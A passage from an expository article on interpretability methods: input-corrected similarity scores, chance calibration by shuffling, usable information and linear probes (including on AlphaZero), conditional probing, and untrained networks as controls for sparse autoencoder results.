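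From block 5 on, almost none of these scores detects a relationship between the layers. Cui and colleagues suggest that the deep layers differ because ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain different classes. The layers may instead be related in ways that none of the scores can measure. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations, because nobody knows how similar the deep layers should be.

The largest improvement came from comparing networks across datasets. Cui and colleagues took a multilingual text network, trained copies of it further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, and measured how far each copy had moved from the original. They expected a copy to stay closer to the original if its language was more like English, which made up the largest share of the original training text. The rank correlation between CKA and the similarity of the languages was −0.231, so the order was partly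 backwards. With dCKA, the correlation was 0.717. For four styles of picture, from photographs to doodles, dCKA raised the correlation from 0.675 to 0.751. (The preprint had −0.358 and 0.924 for the languages, and 0.804 and 0.895 for the pictures.) They attribute CKA's weaker result for the languages to measuring each copy on text in its own language, which made CKA vary with the text as well as the network. However, four languages are a small sample for a rank correlation.

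The effect was small in another test, where Cui and colleagues checked whether networks with similar layers also had similar accuracy on corrupted photographs. The average correlation was weak and rose only from 0.139 to 0.145. They also say that plain CKA is adequate for comparing networks on a single dataset, where the two scores should lead to similar conclusions.

### Limits of the correction

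The formula assumes that the input's contribution is a fixed multiple of $K^0$ added to everything else. Cui and colleagues tested this by adding squares and higher powers of the input similarity to the regression. This hardly improved the fit, although it helped slightly in the deepest layers. They think the assumption may fail there, which would explain why the correction helps mainly in early blocks. When they subtracted the previous layer's matrix instead of the input's, detection improved in deep blocks. But this discards what all the earlier layers contributed, so it measures only one layer's own contribution.

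The result also depends on how similarity between inputs is measured. The upright white stroke from the earlier sections is one pixel wide, so it shares no white pixel with a copy moved one pixel to the side, and the inner product of their raw pixels is zero. If a layer places the two close together, the correction leaves nearly all of that similarity in $dK$. The layer then appears to have learned something difficult, although a slight blur would produce much of the same similarity. Repeating the correction with $K^0$ computed from blurred images or edge maps shows how much of the residual such simple processing can explain.

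The regression, as Cui and colleagues write it, has no constant term. This doesn't matter for CKA, because the entries of a centred matrix add up to zero, but it is a problem for RSA, which uses distances, and these are always positive. Suppose that input distances of 1, 2 and 3 become 1.5, 2 and 2.5 in a layer, which is half the input distance plus 1. The formula gives an $\alpha$ of 0.93 and residuals of 0.57, 0.14 and −0.29. Two networks that both did this would have identical residuals and a perfect dRSA, though neither had changed the order of the input distances. Including a constant in the regression reduces all three residuals to zero.

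The correction can also remove structure that the network learned. Suppose a network learns to sort photographs by season, and the pixels already group them by overall colour in nearly the same way. Least squares attributes everything the layer shares with the pixels to the pixels, so the learned grouping disappears from $dK$ along with the inherited one. A small residual therefore means that the input could explain the layer's similarities, though training may still have contributed to them. Comparison with an untrained copy of the network is a better test of whether it did. Cui and colleagues advise against the correction in some neuroscience applications, where the structure of the input may be part of what researchers want to study.

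### Pixel models in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have the same difficulty. If pictures of faces evoke similar activity in a brain region, the region may represent faces, or it may respond to the round, pale shape that the pictures share. The RSA score comes from their usual method, representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini described in 2008. Researchers build a matrix of dissimilarities between the brain responses to each pair of pictures. They then build a matrix from each candidate explanation, which can include the pixels, and correlate it with the first.

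Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 such candidates with activity in the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. The activity came from brain scans of people and cell recordings from monkeys, who saw almost the same 96 pictures. One candidate was the picture's colour values, and another was the object's filled-in outline, or silhouette (unrelated to the silhouette score). The table gives rank correlations (Kendall's τ) with IT.

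| Candidate | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Colour values of the picture | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Filled-in outline | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 27 simpler models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Trained deep network, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Trained deep network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |

Noise in the human data limits even a perfect model to between 0.26 and 0.48, so layer 7 comes fairly close. In monkeys, its advantage is 0.25 over the colour values and 0.12 over the outlines. A fixed procedure that keeps only the object's shape therefore accounts for about half of the advantage that would have been credited to the network if pixels were the only control. In the early visual cortex, the outlines scored 0.21 and layer 7 only 0.06, so the deep network's advantage is limited to certain regions.

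Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte also found, in the same data, one cluster inherited from the inputs and another that the inputs couldn't explain. Human faces clustered together in many of the simple models, including the outlines, because the photographs all showed them from the front at about the same size. In IT, human faces also clustered with animal faces of very different shapes and colours, and none of the simple models reproduced that. To quantify such differences, they measured how much of the variation in each matrix a set of category divisions could explain. The result was 0.4 for human IT and below 0.16 for every model without heavy training on labels. They estimated uncertainty by bootstrapping over the pictures, much as for the gain above.

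Some studies build the separation into the stimuli. In *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008) measured the similarity of novel shapes from the shapes' parameters, from how well people could tell them apart, and from brain activity. They could then test whether brain activity followed the physical or the perceptual measure. In *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation*, Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) found that inferior temporal cortex (IT) explained people's similarity judgements better than early visual cortex or a range of computational models did.

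Low-level models are still common in this field. *A Multitude of Neural Representations Behind Multisensory “Social Norm” Processing* compares brain activity with matrices for pixel values and average brightness, and also with matrices for emotional tone and for living versus non-living things. *Neural Heterogeneity Underlying Behavioral Equivalence*, a 2026 study of electrical brain activity, uses both a model of low-level attributes and a model of emotion categories.

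Listing the correlations side by side isn't always enough, because the pixel matrix and the category matrix may themselves be correlated. Partial correlation allows for this. If $r_{LC}$ is the correlation between layer and category, $r_{LP}$ between layer and pixels, and $r_{CP}$ between category and pixels, the correlation between layer and category with the pixels held constant is

$$r_{LC\cdot P} = \frac{r_{LC} - r_{LP}\,r_{CP}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{LP}^2)(1-r_{CP}^2)}} .$$

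With correlations of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.2/0.69, or about 0.29, so roughly two fifths of the apparent match with the category disappears. For a single network, this is often a more useful form of Cui and colleagues' correction because it needs no second network.

### Calibrating a score against chance

Similarity scores also aren't always zero for unrelated tables. For two tables of independent Gaussian noise with $n$ rows and $d$ columns each, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,000 images and 1,000 neurons, that is 0.5. With 20 images and 10,000 neurons, it would be above 0.99, so the 20-image example above needs caution. The effect is smaller for real activations, because they vary in far fewer independent directions than there are neurons, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much smaller.

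Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimate the chance level by shuffling. They keep one table fixed, shuffle the rows of the other so that each image is paired with the wrong partner, and recompute the score, 200 times in their experiments. The threshold $\tau$ is about the 95th percentile of these values, and the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

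for a score whose maximum is 1. A CKA of 0.55 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.10.

If a researcher searches all pairs of layers and reports the best match, the shuffled runs must include the same search. Two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs, and the highest of 576 chance values is higher than a typical one. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of a network and take the maximum each time.

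They used this to re-examine a claim by Huh and colleagues that networks trained on images and networks trained on text become more alike as they improve. Across 204 pairs of networks, the correlation between CKA and the text network's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between ability and a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that the networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

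The overlap between neighbours has a small and predictable chance level. If each item has $k$ neighbours among $n$ items, two unrelated tables share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of them on average, whatever the number of columns. This makes the overlap convenient for comparing a layer with its input, since the two tables rarely have the same width. With 2,000 images and ten neighbours, the chance level is 0.5%, so an overlap of 40% between pixel neighbours and layer neighbours would mean that much of the layer's local structure was already present in the pixels.

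Other papers use or extend the method. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffling to all its similarity measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) derives the chance levels exactly and finds that a debiased version of CKA averages zero under shuffling. It also finds that calibrating neighbour overlap against a single shared baseline doesn't reverse the order of pairs whose scores clearly differ. But in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), only three of eight values returned to zero in a shuffled control.

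Shuffling doesn't replace the input control, because it breaks every connection between the two tables, including the one due to their sharing the same images. Two scrambled networks that inherited similar matrices from the pixels would therefore score far above the shuffled level, and the test would correctly detect a relationship that neither network had learned. Gröger and colleagues treat the influence of the inputs as a separate problem and cite Cui and colleagues' correction for it.

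A researcher can combine the two by subtracting the input from both matrices, computing dCKA, and then shuffling the rows and columns of one corrected matrix in the same order to find the chance level for what remains. Gröger and colleagues' guarantee assumes that any image could have been paired with any other, so images that come in groups, such as near-duplicate frames from one clip, need a restricted shuffle that keeps the groups intact.

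## Information present in the input and information a layer makes easy to read

A layer computes its activations from the raw input, so they can't contain information about the input that wasn't already there. Yet linear probes usually predict the category of a photograph better from a late layer than from the pixels. The idea of probing a network layer by layer grew out of this puzzle, in Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They illustrate it with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a printout of the file's bytes. Both contain enough information to tell whether there is a lion, but a person can tell quickly only from the picture.

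### The data processing inequality

Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ the activations of a layer and $Y$ a property such as "contains a lion". The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ in bits, which is one bit for a fair coin. $H(Y\mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, for someone who knows $X$. The mutual information is the difference,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X).$$

The data processing inequality states that $I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$ whenever $X$ determines $Z$. The proof splits the information that $X$ and $Z$ jointly hold about $Y$ in two ways:

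$$I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y\mid X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y\mid Z).$$

$Z$ adds no information once $X$ is known, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, and the inequality follows. That last term is also the amount of information the layer loses, which ranges from none, if the layer only reorders the pixels, to all of it, if the layer turns every image into zeros.

So mutual information can't measure what a layer adds, because the gain over the input would always be zero or negative. It can also be the same for very different representations. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a table that assigns every sentence its own integer. The integer would be useless in practice, but it has the same mutual information with any property of the sentence as the activations of the language network BERT. Pimentel and colleagues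 concluded from the inequality in 2020 that probing is not meaningful, while Hewitt and colleagues concluded that probing should not try to estimate mutual information.

### Information for a limited reader

Mutual information is defined without any limit on the reader's computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) add such a limit in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Their example is a set of intercepted messages in a code that takes an enormous amount of work to break. The interceptor could in principle work out the sender's plans from the messages, but learns almost nothing from them until someone decrypts them.

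To define usable information, first choose a set $\mathcal V$ of functions that the reader can compute. Each function $f$ takes a value $x$ and returns a probability for every possible $y$, and it can also make a prediction without any input, written $f[\varnothing]$. Then

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big],$$

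$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The quantity $-\log f[x](y)$ is small when $f$ gives the true answer a high probability. Usable information is therefore how much seeing $X$ improves the reader's best predictions of $Y$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is smaller, processing $X$ can increase usable information. For example, suppose $X$ is encrypted text, $t$ decrypts it, and $\mathcal V$ is a set of ordinary language-processing functions. Then $I_{\mathcal V}(t(X)\to Y)$ is large, while $I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)$ is close to zero.

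Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because the processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. The two papers differ in wording. The inequality still holds for mutual information, and usable information is a different quantity that doesn't obey it.

For a linear reader, which can only compute weighted sums, usable information is proportional to $r^2$, the share of the variance of $Y$ that the best linear regression explains. Suppose each function in $\mathcal V$ predicts a number $y$ with a normal distribution of variance ½, centred on a weighted sum of the entries of $x$. Then $-\log f[x](y)$ is the squared error plus a constant, so the usable information is the variance of $Y$ minus the smallest mean squared error, which equals $r^2\cdot\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. Comparing the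 $r^2$ of a layer with the $r^2$ of the raw input therefore measures how much usable information the layer has added for a linear reader.

### A layer of two units

Take two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The target is their product. (This is the earlier problem of the four points that no straight line separates, with −1 in place of 0.)

The best linear regression on the inputs predicts 0 every time, so $r^2 = 0$. Its weights depend on how the target varies with each input, and the average of $x_1\cdot x_1x_2$ is the average of $x_2$, which is zero. The same holds for $x_2$.

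Now add a layer with two units, $h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\,-x_1-x_2)$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Target $x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In every row the target is $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, so linear regression on the units gives $r^2 = 1$.

The layer has created no information. The inputs carry two bits and the units only 1.5, because the units no longer distinguish (1, −1) from (−1, 1). Both hold the full one bit about the product. The layer changes how much work the reader must do to recover the product, and the size of that change depends on the reader.

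| Reader | $r^2$ from inputs | $r^2$ from units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, using one number only | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Linear, using both numbers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear, with the product of the two numbers added | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The layer doesn't help a reader that can multiply, or one so limited that it always predicts the same value, so the gain is largest for readers in between.

The layer loses information about a different target, $x_1$ itself. The inputs predict it with $r^2 = 1$, but the units reach only 0.5. A better reader doesn't help, because when both units are 0, $x_1$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1.

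A map also shows only some of the information present, because it relies on distances. The four inputs form the corners of a square, and both nearest neighbours of each corner have the opposite product. The units place the two inputs with product −1 at the same point but the two with product 1 at separate points. A map of the layer would therefore show three groups, although a straight line separates the two products. So a linear probe can succeed on a layer whose map doesn't have one cluster per category.

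### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess only by playing against itself. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, because the rules and the training procedure both have short descriptions, standard information theory seems to imply that AlphaZero's large network learned almost nothing. Like Xu and colleagues, they resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing power.

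McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether concepts from human chess become easier to read inside the network. The raw input is 119 planes of 8 by 8 squares, or 7,616 numbers. Most planes use 1 to mark the squares occupied by one kind of piece and 0 for the rest, in either the current position or one of the seven before it. The main body of the network has 20 blocks, each of which outputs 16,384 activations.

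The researchers used 93 concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and wrote another 116, such as whether a side can capture the opposing queen. The input position determines the values of nearly all these concepts, so no block can hold more information about them than the input does.

For every concept, block and saved stage of training, they trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and, for the numerical concepts, tested it on 30,000 others. The numerical probes choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

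$$\frac1N\sum_n \big(w\cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_i |w_i| + \lambda|b| ,$$

where $z_n$ is the vector of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ the value of the concept. The penalty pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the probe simple. The score is $r^2$, or for yes-or-no concepts the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect probe gives 1.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues ran the same probe on the network's input and, as a second control, trained probes to predict random numbers. In the journal version of their paper (2022), they report that the random-number probes scored zero everywhere. They also use the untrained network as a baseline, since random layers can raise probe scores too.

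The probe for Stockfish's total score, its overall judgement of a position, had an $r^2$ above 0.75 after ten blocks from step 64,000 of a million training steps onwards. The $r^2$ was very low early in training and began to rise substantially only after 16,000 steps. McGrath and colleagues describe low scores on the input as a consistent pattern across many concepts. They plot the input scores but don't give the numbers in the text, so readers can't calculate the gain over the input from the text.

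Queen captures show what the blocks could be adding. If no piece stands between them, a rook on a1 or h1 can take an enemy queen on a8 or h8 exactly when both are on the same file. This is the $x_1x_2$ problem again, and no weighted sum of the planes solves it. The network also needs several blocks to connect distant squares, because each filter covers only 3 by 3 squares. When McGrath and colleagues applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations, one factor in the first block tracked diagonal moves of three squares or fewer. Probe accuracy for checks and queen captures rose over the same early blocks.

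### Piece counts and fading concepts

A side's material is the sum of its pieces' values: 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. This is a weighted sum of the input planes, and the probes could read it directly from the input and from every block at every stage of training. A map of block 10 that arranged positions by White's material would therefore be poor evidence of learning.

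The difference between the two sides' material is also a weighted sum of the planes, so a linear probe without a penalty would recover it exactly from the input. The sparse probe succeeded only on the trained network, and it did better in deeper blocks. McGrath and colleagues infer that the penalty restricts the probe to a small part of the input and that the later blocks encode the difference more compactly.

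A rough calculation supports them. Pawns can stand on 48 squares and other pieces on 64, so the exact weights for one side add up to 48 + 64 × (3 + 3 + 5 + 9) = 1,328. The smallest $\lambda$ that the researchers tried for such concepts was 0.003, which makes the penalty about 4 for one side and about 8 for the difference. Suppose one side's material has a standard deviation of 10 points. A probe that reads it exactly removes a squared error of 100 and adds a penalty of 4. If the difference has a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, reading it exactly removes 6.25 and adds 8, so the probe has a lower loss if it ignores the input.

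So the trained blocks made the difference in material easier for a sparse linear reader to read, but did not help an ordinary linear one. The penalty also depends on scale. The piece planes contain only 0s and 1s, while activations can reach 15, so a much smaller weight on an activation can have the same effect. This can favour the layer over the input unless the researcher first rescales the columns.

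The pattern was different for Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (roughly, which kinds of piece each side has). In well-trained networks, the probes predicted these scores best from an early block and much worse from later ones. Either the later blocks discard this information once they have used it, or they encode it in a form that a sparse linear probe can't read. A more flexible probe could help to decide, because restoring the accuracy would show that the information was still there, as the product was in the raw $x_1$ and $x_2$. If that probe fails too, the information may be gone, as $x_1$ partly was from the two units, although a different probe might still find it.

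The network may plausibly discard imbalance, because imbalance contributed almost nothing when McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's own evaluation of a position from a handful of Stockfish's scores. A researcher who compared only the input and the last block would have missed that the network ever made these concepts easier to read. The preprint gives the same warning about t-SNE maps of the last layer.

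Most concepts stopped getting easier to read after about block 10. The later blocks may be choosing moves, or they may be computing features that the probes didn't test for, since probes can only test concepts that someone has written down. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* addresses that limitation by searching the network for knowledge that human players lack.

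### Queen exchanges on the map of block 10

The preprint also contains a t-SNE map of block 10 after a million training steps, coloured by Stockfish's total score. Red markers show the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe for that score made its largest errors, and these markers cluster together. In 12 of these positions the probe rated White's chances higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

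McGrath and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs search. Halfway through an exchange of queens, White is a queen down but about to win one back. Stockfish searches further ahead during exchanges, so its formula can leave out the recapture. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for what comes next. They add that this was the first combination of concept, block and training stage they examined.

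The errors are good evidence about block 10. A probe that only counted pieces would score White as a queen down, as Stockfish does, so a higher rating for White suggests that the activations contain some information about the recapture.

The cluster is harder to interpret, because the preprint has no map of the input, and the main text of the journal version drops the map of block 10 as well. Positions in the middle of a queen exchange may resemble one another in the raw planes, because players often exchange queens on the same squares in the same openings. The planes also include earlier positions, so White's queen would always be present in older planes and missing from the newest. If the 12 positions also cluster on a map of the planes, the group in block 10 was already present in the input. If they are scattered there but close together in block 10, the network has grouped positions by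 what can happen next rather than by where the pieces stand. An untrained copy of the network would then show whether this grouping required training.

With so few points, counting neighbours in the full tables would be more reliable than comparing two maps by eye. If 15 marked positions were scattered at random among 30,000, the ten nearest neighbours of a marked position would include about 0.005 other marked ones on average. Even two or three marked neighbours in the input would suggest that the planes already group these positions.

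The comparison also favours block 10 because the researchers selected the positions using an error computed from block 10's own activations. However, they note that many other clusters with extreme scores contain no red markers, so a shared low score doesn't explain the grouping. Another check would be to mark positions where White can take the queen but the probe makes no large error. If these also fall in the cluster, it more likely reflects the capture than how the researchers selected the points.

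### How capable the reader should be

The conclusion about a layer can depend on the probe, as it did for the difference in material. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe as a hypothesis about how a layer encodes a property, and note that some researchers argue for simple probes and others for complex ones. One argument for a linear probe is that each neuron in the next layer also starts from a weighted sum of the activations, so if a linear probe can read a property, a single neuron could compute the same sum. Linear probes are also convenient because their training cannot get stuck in a false optimum. Probes with several layers lose this advantage, and Alain and Bengio considered it premature to adopt them.

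A complex probe may perform the network's computation on the raw input, so that no layer shows a gain over the input. It may also memorise its training examples. Xu and colleagues prove that limiting the set $\mathcal V$ of allowed probes makes usable information easier to estimate from a sample. For typical sets, the error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as many. The bound is looser for richer sets.

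The number of inputs also limits a probe, even if its form stays the same. On ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, Alain and Bengio report a probe error of 99% at the input, 94% after the first block and 31% after the last. To keep the probes small, they averaged every channel over the whole image. If they did the same to the input, its probe received only three numbers, the average red, green and blue, compared with 2,048 numbers from the last block. An error of 99% would then show only that average colour is a poor guide to what a photograph contains. Giving the input's probe 2,048 pixels or simple image features would make the comparison fairer.

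Rather than rely on a single probe, a researcher can run several of increasing capacity on both the raw inputs and the layer's activations, for instance a linear probe, one that also uses products of pairs of features, and a small network. If probes read the inputs as accurately as the activations once they can use products, the layer has made the information only slightly easier to read. The layer has done much more if even a small network is less accurate on the inputs.

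### Adding the input to the probe

Subtracting the input's score from the layer's is flawed because it penalises a layer for dropping information that a linear probe can already read from the input. Let the target be $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, with the same two inputs as before, and let the layer be a single unit with the value $|x_1 + x_2|$. A linear probe gets an $r^2$ of 0.8 from the inputs and 0.2 from the unit, so the gain is −0.6. Yet the unit supplies $x_1x_2$, which is exactly the part of the target that a linear probe can't get from the inputs.

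Hewitt and colleagues solve this with *conditional probing*. They train one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the layer together, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. In the example, the inputs and the unit together give an $r^2$ of 1, so the conditional gain is 0.2.

The experiment used ELMo, a language network with two layers that take account of a word's context. The baseline was the trained layer beneath them, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The table shows the gain over the baseline, in bits of information that a linear probe can use.

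| Property | Plain gain, layer 1 | Plain gain, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, plain subtraction shows a drop of 0.04 bits from the first layer to the second, while conditional probing shows a drop of only 0.02. About half of the apparent loss was therefore information that the word alone supplies. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, part-of-speech information seemed to decay in the later layers, but the part that the word alone doesn't supply lasted much deeper into the network.

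In the sentiment row, the first layer's conditional gain is 0.01 bits below its plain gain. In theory this can't happen, because a probe can ignore the extra numbers it receives. The difference probably comes from fitting the probes to a limited sample, and it roughly indicates which gains are too small to trust.

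## Untrained networks as a second control

The two-unit layer that made the product $x_1x_2$ readable to a linear probe had weights chosen for that purpose, but random weights usually work too. A layer can therefore outperform its raw input without learning anything, and an input control can't detect this.

### What random weights do to the input

With the same two inputs, each 1 or −1, suppose every unit computes $\max(0,\, w_1x_1 + w_2x_2)$ with two random Gaussian weights. The weight with the larger absolute value determines when the unit is active. If that is $w_1$ and it is positive, the unit is active exactly when $x_1 = 1$. Each unit is therefore active under exactly one of four equally likely conditions: $x_1=1$, $x_1=-1$, $x_2=1$ or $x_2=-1$.

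The layer fails if all its units are active for the same two inputs. The other two inputs then both produce zeros, although their products have opposite signs. In every other case, three or more units are enough for linear regression to recover the product exactly. With $n \ge 3$ units, the probability of failure is

$$4\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^n = 4^{\,1-n},$$

which is 1 in 16 for three units and 1 in 262,144 for ten.

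This works because a wide layer spreads the inputs over many new directions, each bent in a different place, and a linear probe can combine them. But the width needed grows quickly with the size of the input. An image of 784 pixels, each 1 or −1, has 306,936 pairwise products, and a linear probe would need about that many units to read all of them exactly. A random layer of 1,000 units gives poor approximations of most of them, whereas training can adapt the same number of units to the few products that matter for the task.

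A map responds differently to a random layer than a probe does. If two inputs are at an angle $\theta$, a very wide layer with Gaussian weights and no constants puts them at an angle $\theta'$ with

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}.$$

The right-hand side decreases as $\theta$ grows, so the layer preserves the order of pairs by angle, and an input's nearest neighbour by angle is still its nearest neighbour after the layer. This is probably why Rauber and colleagues' maps of an untrained MNIST layer and of the pixels looked alike.

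Random layers also shrink the angles between inputs. Two inputs at right angles have a cosine of 0, which rises to 0.32 after one random layer, 0.60 after three and 0.87 after ten. In layers of limited width, random error can eventually exceed the differences that remain, so a deep untrained network can lose groups that were present in its input.

### Four outcomes

Suppose a researcher runs the same linear probe for a yes-or-no property on the raw inputs, an untrained network and a trained one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

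| Raw input | Untrained | Trained | What the result supports | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90% | The property was easy to read from the start, so there is no evidence of learning | A property that the input probe can't read |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | The architecture makes it readable, so there is still no evidence of learning | Whether the trained layer needs fewer neurons or examples |
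| 50% | 50% | 90% | Training made it readable | Other random weights, including some on the same scale as the trained ones |
| 90% | 50% | 90% | Training preserved what random layers lose | Whether changing the activations changes the output |

The third row is the best evidence of learning, but only if the untrained network is a fair baseline. If its random weights are so badly scaled that they give all inputs nearly the same representation, almost any trained network will do better.

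Real scores fall between these rows. On Rauber and colleagues' MNIST maps, the last hidden layer's neighbourhood hit was 5.34 points below that of the pixels before training. Training raised it by 14.58 points, so the gain over the pixels was 9.24 points.

A trained layer can also score below both controls, which suggests that training made it discard the property or encode it in a form the probe can't decode.

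### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

The largest test of untrained networks as a control concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a popular tool for explaining language models. An SAE rebuilds an activation vector $x$ from a few entries in a long list of directions:

$$x \approx b + \sum_j z_j\, d_j .$$

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the amounts $z_j$, nearly all of which are zero, and its decoder holds the directions $d_j$. Each entry $j$ is called a latent. Researchers hope that every latent has a readable meaning, such as "DNA sequences", that reflects something the network learned.

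In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The researchers compared five versions of each model.

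| Version | Weights in the layers | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Gaussian, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Gaussian, as above | Gaussian, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | The model's original starting weights | The original starting values |
| Noise embeddings | Trained | Fresh Gaussian noise every time a token occurs |

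The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the activation vectors had dimensions, or 262,144 for the largest model, and used 32 at a time. The researchers sampled 100 latents from each SAE. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, read passages where a latent was active and wrote an explanation of what the latent responded to. It then read passages with certain tokens marked and judged, from the explanation alone, whether the latent was active on those tokens. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

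For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the version with noise embeddings scored near chance. The trained and random networks also tended to be closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the SAEs rebuilt the activations. The pattern held for another way of scoring explanations and, in the two model sizes the researchers tried, for SAEs trained on ten times as much text.

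The explanation scores also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with only twice as many latents as inputs, and four latents active at a time, reconstructed the activations clearly less accurately but had similar explanation scores.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did, especially in the larger models. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and re-randomising preserves that change. A researcher who used only the step-0 network as a control might therefore mistake an effect of weight size for an effect of learning.

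### Why fresh noise brings the scores down

In all three random versions, a token such as "Stark" enters the network as the same vector every time, even if that vector is random. The activations then depend on the text in a repeatable way, so a latent can respond to "Stark".

The noise version keeps every trained weight but breaks the consistent link between tokens and vectors. "Stark" gets a different vector each time, so the activations carry no information about which words are in the text, and no explanation in terms of words can predict them. Comparing this version with the random ones shows that a good explanation score requires that link but not trained weights.

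The noise version also shows that the scoring procedure doesn't give just any explanation a high score. But it is an easy standard to beat, because any network that retains some information about the words should score above chance. The overlap between the trained and random networks' scores is therefore much stronger evidence than the distance of both from the noise version's scores.

### How sparse structure survives random layers

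Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons why an SAE finds readable latents in a random network. The first is that the structure is inherited. Suppose the data combine many features, of which only a few are present at once, so that $x = Dz$ with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. A random weight matrix $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)\,z .$$

The directions are new, but $z$ is the same, so an SAE can still look for the same few active features. Token embeddings are an extreme case of this sparsity. Each position holds exactly one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so $z$ has a single 1 and $D$ is the embedding table.

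The other possibility is that random layers create sparse structure, which would then come from the architecture. To test this, the researchers made artificial data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and passed both this data and Gaussian noise through a small random network. Before the random network, an SAE needed far fewer active latents to rebuild the structured data than to rebuild the noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, which suggests that the random network had made even the noise fairly sparse. Word vectors from GloVe, an older method based on word co-occurrence, also became easier to rebuild sparsely after random layers.

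The paper does not settle which effect dominates in Pythia. Inheritance seems the better account of the explanation scores. Sparse structure that random layers create from noise is unrelated to particular words, so an explanation written from the text would have nothing to describe. Random layers may well contribute more to the reconstruction scores.

### Single tokens and broader meanings

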